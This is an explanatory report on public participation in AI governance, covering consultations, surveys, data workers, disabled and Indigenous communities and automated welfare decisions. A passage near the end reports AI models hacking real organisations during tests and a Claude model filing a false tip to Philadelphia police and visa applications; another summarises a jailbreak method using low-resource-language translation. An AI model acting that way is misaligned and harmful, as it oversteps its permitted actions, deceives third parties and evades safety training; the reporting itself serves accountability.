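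Nobody has shown that anything similar happened with the Action Plan. IFP found that about 40% of the individual responses were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, even though the notice required names. But an illustrator might well hide her name from clients who use AI, and Australia's government evidently thought an anonymous comment was worth answering.

Governments like to advertise how many comments they receive. The White House called its 10,000 comments a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI, and Canada's department called its consultation the largest in its history. As long as officials treat volume as a measure of public feeling, some people will have a reason to submit fake comments. Fake comments should matter little, because a consultation isn't a vote and repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger.

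Removing duplicates, as NITRD did, catches copied letters but not letters that a model has reworded. Officials could ask commenters to confirm an email address, but a determined faker can create thousands, and stricter identity checks would deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Fake comments are most likely to harm real individuals, because an official who can't tell whether a commenter exists will tend to rely on organisations with familiar names.

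AI can also help people who would otherwise stay silent. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that chatbots could guide people through technical language. AI could also help someone who has an excellent point but writes poor English. A ban on AI-written comments would hurt these people and be nearly impossible to enforce. Officials would do better to judge a comment by its reasons, and to check a personal story when a decision depends on it.

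### Giving comments a better chance

Asking for comments earlier would help when a government would otherwise present a finished document, as Colombia did. But the White House asked before it had a draft, and that didn't help the artists. Governments could ask twice, first about the problem and then about a draft, which readers could later compare with the final text. Each round also needs to be long enough because, as Scassa points out, short deadlines favour people with time and resources over small businesses, charities and anyone with a lot of work at home.

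Some evidence suggests that plain language gets fuller answers. The American consultation on open models asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Aaronson and Moreno found that most respondents answered only a few and that some seemed confused. Many respondents in Colombia and some in Australia also skipped questions. This evidence does not show that simpler questions give respondents more influence. The People's Consultation offered guides for beginners and gave people more than two months to respond, but it drew few submissions, perhaps because it lacked the government's publicity and any promise that ministers would listen.

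Outreach can widen the range of people who reply. Colombia's ministry relied mainly on its own website and social media accounts, and American officials promoted their consultation at Washington think tanks, whose audiences were already following the subject. Australia's live events reached hundreds of people, but nobody published who attended, so they may also have been people who were already following it. A government that wants to hear from benefit claimants or hospital staff probably has to go through organisations those people already trust, or pay for structured discussions such as California's Engaged California programme.

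The evidence is strongest for a duty to explain, because American rulemaking already includes one and courts enforce it. The 2024 air pollution case shows that an unanswered comment can stop a rule. It also shows that the duty most benefits those who can afford to sue, since the challengers were states and companies that could. A lighter duty might be enough for strategies and action plans. Officials would list the main requests, say roughly how many people made each one, and give a reason for accepting or rejecting it. Australia's response came fairly close to this, though no law required it.

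Officials could still reject everything and give bland reasons. But they would have to put those reasons on record, where critics could challenge them, and people might have more cause to write in. Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey across the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD in which only 32% of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. The duty would not be very burdensome, because officials can answer an argument once however many people make it. In the Action Plan, a single paragraph on copyright would have answered about 8,800 comments.

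## What surveys show about the public, researchers and who should decide

Public consultations collect views only from people who choose to respond. Pollsters can pick people at random and pay them a few dollars to answer, so they reach many who would never write to a government about AI. Surveys are therefore the best evidence on whether people in general feel represented in decisions about AI and whether they want a say. Surveys of AI researchers add some evidence on how much researchers would welcome public involvement.

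### Who feels represented

In a national survey of 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024, half felt that current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, while 27% felt that they did. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) reports the survey, which was part of Public Voices in AI, a British research project that ran in 2024 and 2025.

Older people were more likely to feel unrepresented, with 57% of those aged 65 to 74 saying so, compared with 40% of those aged 18 to 24. Young adults don't obviously have more influence over AI, so some of the difference may reflect how comfortable people are with the technology. The overall figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because people might feel just as unrepresented in decisions about tax or hospitals.

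The project tried hard to reach groups that polls tend to miss by recruiting extra participants who had low incomes, had few digital skills, or were Black or Asian. The researchers assessed nine survey providers and chose the one best able to reach these groups, but its panel had only 353 Black members. All of them received an invitation and 198 answered, about half the number the researchers wanted.

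In a sample of 198 people, a result near 50% could be off by about seven percentage points in either direction. That is precise enough to detect large differences, such as those over police use of facial recognition, which concerned 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents but 39% of the public as a whole. The sample was too small to give separate results for groups such as people of Bangladeshi and Chinese backgrounds.

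Answers to a more general question varied less with income and digital skills. Overall, 63% of people were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 68% of people on low incomes and 69% of people with few digital skills. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that the survey probably still included too few people with low digital skills, who may well have the least say.

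To reach some of the people a panel leaves out, the project also worked with community researchers in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton, and funded projects led by groups such as the Migrants' Rights Network, according to UKAIRS's *How to build the AI-enabled society that different members of the public*. A second report from the Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) credits the community researchers with reaching people who seldom appear in AI research. Interviews like these can uncover problems that pollsters didn't think to ask about, but they can't establish how common those problems are.

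The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked the public and AI experts whose views the designers of AI take into account. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 1,013 experts, whom Pew found through the programmes of 21 AI conferences. Three-quarters said designers took men's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, but only 44% said so about women's. The public also thought men were better represented. The experts' answer is more informative because many of them design AI or know the people who do.

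### Who wants a say

In August 2024, McClain and colleagues found that 55% of 5,410 US adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used* reports that, as of June 2026, 53% of adults thought they had little or no say over whether a doctor or other healthcare provider used AI in their care. It also reports that 63% wanted more say and 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

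Both questions were about a person's own life. A patient who wants more say might only want the right to refuse an AI note-taker, not a seat on a hospital committee. A right to refuse wouldn't give her a say over the release of a model like Astra, because nobody can opt out of its effects on other people's computers.

The British survey came closer to covering shared decisions. When asked who should be most responsible for the safe use of AI, 58% of people chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies that develop it, so many must have chosen both. Another option was an independent oversight committee with citizen involvement. Support for this was highest in Northern Ireland, at 48%, so across the whole country it must have been less popular than either regulators or companies. The Northern Irish figure comes from only 156 people.

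About two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, and the share was nearly the same in two surveys that worded the question differently. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation in October and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was highest among Democrats (74%), but most Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) also wanted it. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

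Polls disagree much more about who should be in charge. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside both government and the AI industry. In a Harvard poll described in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters in both parties thought the American public should decide AI's future, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires.

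These polls appeared within five weeks of one another, so support is unlikely to have shifted from the public to an agency to independent experts in that time. Respondents were probably reacting to the choices they were offered. Few would pick billionaires over the public, and an agency staffed by independent experts might satisfy respondents in all three polls. The poll in Gold's article was also commissioned for a group with a position on the issue, a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had worked to defeat in a race for Congress.

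The preference for outsiders makes sense given how little people trust politicians on AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said that neither could do a good job. Many people seem to want someone other than politicians and companies to make decisions about AI, which is different from wanting to make those decisions themselves.

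People are clearer about what AI should not decide. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults had used at least one major AI tool. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make final decisions on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Around half would keep AI out of those decisions entirely.

### Differences between groups and countries

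How pessimistic Americans seem about AI depends on the question. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. The more-concerned share was up from 37% in 2021, but almost all of that rise came by 2023.

Three months earlier, Blue Rose Research (2026) had asked 6,594 members of online panels whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future development, and 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. It also asked about daily life, and people may think first of irritations when asked about that but of cures for disease when asked about the future.

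The Blue Rose figures are useful for comparing groups, since everyone answered the same question.

| Group | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% | 43% |
| Men | 48% | 39% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 47% | 36% |
| Aged 65 and over | 41% | 44% |
| White, no college degree | 41% | 43% |
| White, college degree | 46% | 44% |
| Black | 47% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 46% | 36% |
| Asian | 48% | 36% |
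| Native American | 43% | 39% |

Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans were all more optimistic on balance about AI's future than white Americans, but this does not show that they have less to complain about. In Britain, Black and Asian people were much more worried than others about facial recognition in policing, where a false match could lead to a false accusation. The surveys come from different countries, but answers to a general question about AI's future could easily hide similar worries in the United States.

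The gap in optimism about AI between men and women is wider among experts than among the public. McClain and colleagues found that 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women among the public. The overall expert figure was 56% because most of the experts who answered were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%. Expert opinion therefore depends somewhat on who gets to be an expert, though the experts would have been far more positive than the public with any mix of men and women.

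Views also differ by party and region. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Klaus and Baldassare (2025) found that people in the Bay Area, home to many AI companies, were more concerned than other Californians about bias, harmful content and AI's factual errors. Concern about privacy, fraud and deepfakes varied less between the state's regions.

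Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries compared in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for GovAI, likewise found that people in China and India were often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain.

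That review drew on a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, and Dreksler and colleagues describe the Global South as starkly underrepresented in it. So the regions with the fewest researchers and the least access to lawmakers have also been surveyed the least. Optimism in a few large countries is weak evidence of what people want in the others.

### What AI researchers want from the public

The largest survey of AI researchers on these questions came from University College London (UCL), as part of Public Voices in AI. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected the names of 165,226 people who had written AI papers posted online since 2020, picked 99,516 at random and emailed them an invitation in June 2024. The survey closed on 22 July.

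By then, 7,595 researchers had started the survey, or 7.6% of those invited. O'Donovan and colleagues give this as their response rate, but only 5,318 people finished, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the invitations. People who care about AI's social effects were presumably more likely to open a survey about them, so AI researchers as a whole may be less interested in the public than these results suggest.

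Of the researchers in the sample, 81% were men and 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The sample included 714 researchers working in low- and middle-income countries (17% of the sample, or 19% of those who named a country). But 60% of them were in China or India, so fewer than 300 people represented 45 other countries. The survey was in English only.

*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) reports that these researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning in how people use AI systems rather than in what developers build. There is a reasonable case for this, since outsiders' local knowledge is most useful for systems that are already running. But people who are consulted only downstream have no part in deciding whether to build or release a model, and some of the harm may be hard to undo once the model is in use.

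The report also found that researchers tended to hold a "deficit model" of the public, the belief that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it. This implies that the public needs teaching more than a say. Answers to an open question fit this finding. The team asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 replies by hand. About 200 researchers (5.4%) named the public's poor understanding of AI, while only 0.1% named the public's lack of involvement.

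Respondents could give only one main worry, so the 0.1% doesn't show that researchers oppose public involvement. Another 3.9% were most worried that a few powerful actors would control AI, and 3.2% about development for profit. A majority also thought that the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. Researchers evidently care who controls AI, but they rarely think of public involvement as part of the solution.

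Researchers could be allies of the public on some subjects. Both groups ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the top harms. Only a quarter of researchers would let companies use whatever text and images they can find in public as training data. Among academics, 47% wanted companies to get the creator's explicit permission first, as did 43% of researchers in industry. The artists whose comments did not influence the American action plan therefore had considerable support among AI researchers.

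The survey became best known for a different result, that only 3.4% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term dangers, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Another 4.0% named the problem of keeping AI under human control or in line with human values, and 2.0% named the arrival of very advanced AI. If nobody gave more than one of these answers, the total would be a little over 9%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, agrees in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". A researcher might also rank extinction below misinformation because extinction seems less likely, and still want people to work on preventing it.

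The result is also old. The paper came out in March 2026, but the researchers answered in the summer of 2024, about two years before OpenAI's Astra. Pew's survey of experts is also from 2024. The 2026 polls surveyed the public, so they don't show whether researchers have changed their minds.

Experts outside companies are wary of leaving everything to companies. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in the private sector. Of all the experts surveyed, 57% wanted more control over AI in their own lives, almost the same share as among the public.

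### Wanting a say and taking part

A poll can record an opinion formed seconds earlier. In the British survey, 59% of people were concerned about the use of AI to assess eligibility for welfare benefits, but only 18% had heard of this use. At least 41% of the public were concerned about something they had not heard of before. Their reaction is still worth knowing, since a claimant may see at once what could go wrong. But it is not an informed judgement, and it might change after an hour with the details. Arnstein had the same objection to the playground surveys.

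Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, question the growing use of surveys to engage the public in AI. Surveys are a rather thin form of consultation because the researcher writes the questions and the possible answers, and respondents can't ask what a term means or propose a different option.

Polls also measure poorly how much people care. The voters in Gold's article wanted the public to decide AI's future, yet they ranked AI last of 13 issues. A legislator who ignored them on AI would probably lose few votes, while a company with billions of dollars at stake will follow the legislation closely. This helps explain how two-thirds of a country can want more regulation for months without getting it.

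Willingness to take part is even harder to measure, because polls only include people who were willing to answer them. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 86% of the 4,069 panel members invited to Pew's June 2026 survey responded. The response rate falls to 3% when it also counts everyone who had declined to join the panel or had dropped out of it. Pew adjusts its results for traits such as age and education, but it can't easily adjust for a general reluctance to answer surveys.

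More than half of Americans told Pew that they wanted more control over AI, but only a small share of people take part in government consultations on it. The White House received 10,068 responses on its AI Action Plan, or about four for every 100,000 American adults. Canada's consultation drew about 30 participants for every 100,000 residents.

This comparison makes the public look more hypocritical than it is. People can consistently want control over AI in their own lives without writing to the White House about national strategy. Most people probably never heard that these consultations were open, and those who did had good reason to doubt that writing in would change anything. A fairer test would be to ask people whether they want a say, then offer the same people a real chance to have one.

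How people are invited clearly matters. Pew contacted its panel members individually, reminded them and paid them between $5 and $20. In the British survey, 62% of invited panel members responded, and 222 people took part by telephone because they didn't use the internet or preferred to talk. A personal invitation to a short task can evidently attract many people who would not answer an open call, but they might not give up several weekends.

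Even a project designed to find new voices can end up with people who have already been consulted about AI. Public Voices in AI had an advisory panel of members of the public, some of whom wrote about it in Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts*. They included a retired librarian, a full-time carer and a housewife. Some panel members had already taken part in a public panel on AI in 2023, or had advised on AI in healthcare as patients. Over the year, some became more optimistic about AI and others more concerned. They wanted far more people to have the same opportunity, but accepted that some "may not be interested in getting involved at all".

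## Groups that bear the effects but are seldom asked

Most evidence about the people missing from witness lists, comment files and survey samples comes from individual cases documented through interviews, fieldwork and court records.

### Data workers and content moderators

Chatbots depend on data workers, who label examples, rank a model's answers and read disturbing material so that software can learn to recognise it. Content moderators do similar work on social media posts. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers, hired through a contractor called Sama and paid less than $2 an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic. Their work was part of a safety measure, and they would have known which instructions made no sense and which labels were guesses.

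Their working conditions can hide that knowledge. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* describes testimony that moderators could lose pay for missing automated targets, even when the material was complex and unclear. A moderator in that position has good reason to guess quickly instead of questioning a bad rule. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) points out that labellers also usually see data without its context. According to *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), most research on how platforms are governed relies on assumptions about what moderators do.

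The work also harms some of the people who do it. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites a 2025 survey by the labour rights group Equidem, in which 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya reported 60 incidents of psychological harm, including panic attacks and post-traumatic stress. Some workers may have reported more than one incident, so fewer than 60 people may have been harmed.

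Secrecy is the main barrier to hearing from data workers. Many sign non-disclosure agreements, and *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, says these agreements routinely stop them from reporting harm. When Equidem's researchers looked for people to interview, 75 of 105 workers in Colombia and 68 of 110 in Kenya declined, according to Tech Policy Press' *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence*. Some may have been busy or wary of strangers. But one Colombian moderator, quoted in Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* (2025), was afraid that even describing nightmares to a therapist would break the agreement.

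AWU-CWA and TechEquity, a union and a campaign group that surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, describe complex webs of contractors separating the workers from the large companies whose tools they help build. A worker who spots a dangerous gap in the labelling rules may not know who wrote them. Policy debates can also overlook these workers. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the Kenyan organiser Joan Kinyua explains that talk of "platform workers" usually meant delivery riders and Uber drivers, and left out data labellers.

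Companies dispute parts of this picture. Scale AI, a large supplier of labelled data, told AFP (2025) that it warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop a task at any time, offers an anonymous hotline, and pays at least the local minimum wage. Even if all of this is true, workers could still lack a say, because a hotline for distress doesn't let them change a labelling rule. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford project that rates employers, gave Sama three points out of ten and found that data workers in general often lack meaningful ways to be heard.

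Moderators had to sue to change how their work is done. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to more than 10,000 current and former moderators in the United States, and to give moderators tools that mute the sound and show video in black and white by default. Even a new moderator might have suggested these modest changes. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) used European data-protection law to investigate how moderators are treated. That law entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them.

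### Disabled people

Jutta Treviranus, who directs a centre for inclusive design in Toronto, tested models for self-driving cars with footage of a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. The models would have driven on and hit her. Treviranus later tested models trained on more data, including more examples of wheelchair users, and they made the same mistake with greater confidence. Most wheelchair users travel in the direction they face, so the extra data had trained the models to predict that her friend would too.

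More data therefore won't always protect someone who is unusual, and an average score can hide the failure. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time for most people but only 50% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of the population. Its overall accuracy is still 98.5%. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models, and adds that developers often discard examples on which labellers disagree, which may be the ones that would have revealed it.

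Disabled people also depend more than most on public services that use software to ration help. In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people on Medicaid would get. Nurses had previously had more discretion over this decision. Colin Lecher reported for *The Verge* in 2018 that one woman with cerebral palsy had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people who had lost hours, and the case revealed that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. The error affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their care.

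In 2018 a judge stopped the state from using the algorithm because officials had not given the public proper notice of the change. Disabled people could challenge the system because the state had failed in its duty to consult them. But they had felt its effects from the start, and the error was discovered only because some of them found a lawyer willing to examine the software.

An ordinary consultation is a poor way to hear from disabled people, because taking part is harder for them. An evening meeting is little use to someone whose carer leaves at six, and a long online form may not work with a screen reader. Paying people for their time is fair, but the payment can count as income and reduce a means-tested benefit. Organisers can deal with most of these problems if they ask participants beforehand what they need, though meeting those needs will cost money.

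### Indigenous peoples and languages that AI handles poorly

Language models learn mostly from English and a few other widely written languages. *Education-Centered Critical Policy Analysis of AI* (Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that Ghana's languages lack digitised text, labelled data and recorded speech. Some of these languages, such as Akan, have millions of speakers. Developers still have little material in them to train on and, often, nobody on the team who would notice a bad answer.

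The result can be a safety problem for everyone. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several such languages, they got harmful answers to 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the figures don't describe current models, but they show how safety training in one language can fail to carry over to another. A Zulu speaker on the testing team would probably have found the gap quickly.

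Language barriers also keep people out of the discussion. The largest survey of AI researchers on public involvement was only in English, and a government that publishes a technical consultation in one official language will hear little from people who are more fluent in another. Translating the documents helps if someone can also read the replies in those languages.

Indigenous peoples have a further claim to be consulted because they are peoples with their own institutions. The United Nations declaration on their rights, adopted in 2007, calls on states to consult them through their own representatives and to seek their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws that may affect them. A comment period in which a First Nation counts as one of 11,000 respondents falls far short of that standard. The declaration is not a binding treaty, but it explains why the critics of Canada's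 AI council asked for a separate process between governments.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is an example of a community starting the project itself. It wanted software to transcribe its archive of recordings in te reo Māori, so in 2018 it held a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build a speech recogniser. Companies wanted to buy the data, but Te Hiku kept control of them under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship.

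People gave their voices because they trusted the broadcaster, and a foreign company would have struggled to earn that trust. The community also decided what the technology was for. But it had no control over anyone else's models. OpenAI later trained its Whisper speech system partly on Māori audio, and people at Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked them.

Ghana's government also wants to gather local-language data, and its AI strategy proposes paying for projects that collect, transcribe and label it. Nyaaba and colleagues object that the strategy treats these languages mainly as material for building AI and includes little about how AI might help a child who learns best in Ewe or Dagbani. Their objection is partly about who was in a position to raise the subject.

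### Teachers, pupils and parents

President John Dramani Mahama launched Ghana's AI strategy in Accra in April 2026. Education is the first of its eight pillars, and one programme aims to train more than a million "AI-ready" young people by 2033. Schools will therefore carry out much of the strategy. Nyaaba and nine other education researchers read it closely to find out how it treats the people in schools.

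They found that the strategy treats teachers, pupils and parents mainly as recipients. Its acknowledgements list ministries, regulators and technical agencies as contributors, and the public bodies it names as key stakeholders include the central bank and the tax authority. Teachers' unions, parent-teacher associations and teacher-training colleges have no comparable role. The strategy recommends courses for teachers but does not treat them as people who might know whether the plan will work.

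A teacher would probably have noticed some of the strategy's gaps. The strategy's goals include teaching pupils to use AI to be more productive, but it doesn't explain how they should disclose that use or how anyone should grade the result. It proposes lessons on data protection but has no detailed rules on the data that schools and software vendors will hold about children. Pupils could have contributed too. Nyaaba and colleagues cite American research in which middle and high school students raised concerns about surveillance, consent and relying too much on AI.

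The researchers examined a document, so they can't establish who was consulted. Officials may have met teachers without acknowledging them, and a ten-year national strategy might reasonably leave grading rules for later. The researchers also acknowledge a professional stake in AI and education in Ghana. But they cite a 2021 study of other countries' AI strategies that found much the same mix of government, industry, universities and technical experts. The obstacle seems to be how governments define the subject. If they see education as a way to supply the economy with workers, employers are the obvious people to consult.

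In England, pupils changed a decision about how they were graded. When the pandemic cancelled exams in 2020, the exam regulator used a statistical formula, far simpler than today's AI, to adjust teachers' predicted grades. The formula relied heavily on each school's past results, so a brilliant pupil at a school with a weak record could lose a grade regardless of her own work. It lowered about 39% of teachers' A-level grades. Very small classes largely kept their teachers' grades, which tended to help private schools.

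Pupils protested, and the government went back to the teachers' grades four days after the results came out. The regulator had consulted the public that spring and received more than 12,000 responses, but few people can judge a formula from a description of its principles. Pupils and teachers could have judged its effects if the regulator had shown them what it would have done to the previous year's results, school by school.

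### People subject to automated public decisions

Benefit claimants face a similar problem, but often alone and unaware that others share it. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, in some cases after a risk-scoring model had flagged them for checks. Parents had to repay sums that ruined some of them, and many could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

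Dutch authorities have since promoted algorithm registers, public lists of the software that government bodies use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked how much an outsider could learn about safety from such a list. They studied one Dutch city, whose register covered 18 systems in use, and focused on a program called Avola. It applies the written welfare rules to produce a recommendation on whether someone is eligible, and a caseworker makes the final decision.

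Eight people took part. Four worked for the city, two for municipal ombudsmen, who investigate residents' complaints, and two for civil society organisations. Six of them received a diagram, based mostly on the register, of Avola and the bodies that oversee it, and added what they thought was missing. The researchers then worked out how each safeguard might fail.

If a claimant's record is out of date, a possibility raised by someone from an ombudsman's office, Avola may wrongly recommend a refusal. The caseworker could overrule it, but would have to justify doing so in writing and may be short of time, as a participant from civil society pointed out, and so may accept the recommendation. If the claimant complains, the complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city doesn't track error rates, so other claimants could have the same problem without anyone noticing the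 pattern or the developer correcting it.

The scenario is hypothetical, and de Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. But none of it was apparent from the register, which emphasised that a human makes the final decision. The register also recorded that the city had assessed the risks to privacy and fundamental rights, but the city did not publish its findings. The researchers were allowed to read the rights assessment. Its answer to a question about how the city measured errors was that they happened but were too marginal to quantify.

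Some of the new information therefore came from a document that the city had not published, rather than from the participants. The study improved the analysis of what could go wrong, but it does not report any change to Avola. The city would still need to act on the analysis.

### When intermediaries can stand in

Nobody who had applied for benefits through Avola took part in the study. De Troya and colleagues chose intermediaries partly because harmed people often need legal or technical help to prove the harm. The choice also fits Himmelreich's preference for strengthening existing institutions. An ombudsman has seen many more cases than a single claimant and can require the city to cooperate with an investigation. A claimant may also be afraid of losing her income.

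Intermediaries are most useful when the people affected don't know that they are affected. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine government data and flag possible welfare fraud in certain neighbourhoods, most of them poor, without telling the residents it had assessed. Those residents could hardly have brought a case themselves, but civil society groups took the government to court. In 2020 the judges ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the state stopped using the system.

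Ombudsmen and campaigners are weaker substitutes for claimants in judging how a mistake affects someone's life, or which mistakes are worse. The ombudsmen's staff had doubts about the exercise, and one noted that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the diagram. Ombudsmen also learn mostly from people who complain. Claimants who are wrongly refused and give up will not appear in their files, and they may well be the ones in most difficulty. An organisation that speaks for claimants should at least be able to show how it hears from those people, and claimants should have a chance to correct it.

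Even an accurate account from a capable intermediary with official standing does not guarantee a response. The Dutch national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of 232 families in 2017, more than three years before the government fell.

### Outsiders affected by AI tests

Another group, which came to light in 2026, is the people and organisations affected by AI models still being tested. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked into real organisations during safety tests (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). The organisations Anthropic's models hacked had not noticed, according to The Record, and the company had not yet reached one of them when it published its account. These organisations had not bought the model or agreed to a test, so they would not appear on any list of users.

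At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to remember seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

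The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Following it up could have harmed a bereaved family or an innocent person who happened to fit a description. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

That complaint covers an 81-day delay. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it. A rule requiring companies to report incidents as soon as they find them would have shortened the delay by at most nine days. Shortening the rest would require companies to check sooner what their models have done.

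In October, after Anthropic also reported that a model had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, the White House's AI task force demanded "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". It called notification "not optional" but did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

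The more detailed arrangements for reporting AI incidents are mostly between companies and government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary federal guidance from the same month, which sets up channels for reporting incidents and near-misses to three agencies. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also defines reporting as notifying a government authority and mentions affected parties only in connection with the response. NIST, the US standards institute, included developers, academics, officials and security professionals in its list of who should attend its workshop on managing AI incidents, but no civil society groups.

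The people affected should hear first, or at the same time as the authorities, because they can often limit the damage. A police department that knows a tip is false can discard it, while a federal agency can only pass the message on. European data-protection law offers a precedent. A company that discovers a breach of personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and it must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high.

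The public can wait a little longer and may not need every name. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names at the request of some of them, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). A victim may not want to reveal a weakness it hasn't yet fixed. Hoefer points out that a candid report can also help someone who wants to sue the company that wrote it. Companies will therefore be tempted to write guarded reports, and outsiders will learn less about what happened to them.

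Notification is only the lowest level of participation. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that the city's police met Anthropic's representatives after learning of the tip. But the police had no say in whether a model should practise on live websites. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. It announced this in the same report that disclosed the tip, so the police complaint can't have been the reason.

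### How far these cases reach

Cases like these can show step by step how a group is shut out, but not how often it happens. Most are known because a court, a journalist or a company's own review uncovered them. A benefits program that works well attracts no lawsuit, and neither does one that harms people who never find a lawyer. The known community projects are just as unrepresentative. Te Hiku is well known because it worked, and projects that ran out of money are much harder to find.

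Interviews have the same problem on a smaller scale. More than two-thirds of the Colombian workers whom Equidem's researchers approached declined to speak. They may have had worse experiences than those who agreed, or they may have had little to complain about. Neither the existing interviews nor more interviews with volunteers can settle which is true.

A fairer estimate would start from a list that includes systems whether or not anything has gone wrong with them, as the Dutch registers do, despite their gaps. Researchers could pick 100 systems at random and check whether anyone subject to each one helped design it or assess its risks, and whether that changed anything.

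## Citizens' assemblies and other organised public discussions

Organisers of public discussions choose the participants, usually by lottery, and give them time and information before asking what they think. This is meant to avoid the self-selection of comment periods and the snap opinions of polls. In a citizens' assembly, which Americans often call a civic assembly, participants write recommendations together. In a deliberative poll, they answer the same questions before and after the discussion, so researchers can measure how much their opinions changed.

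### From invitation to official response

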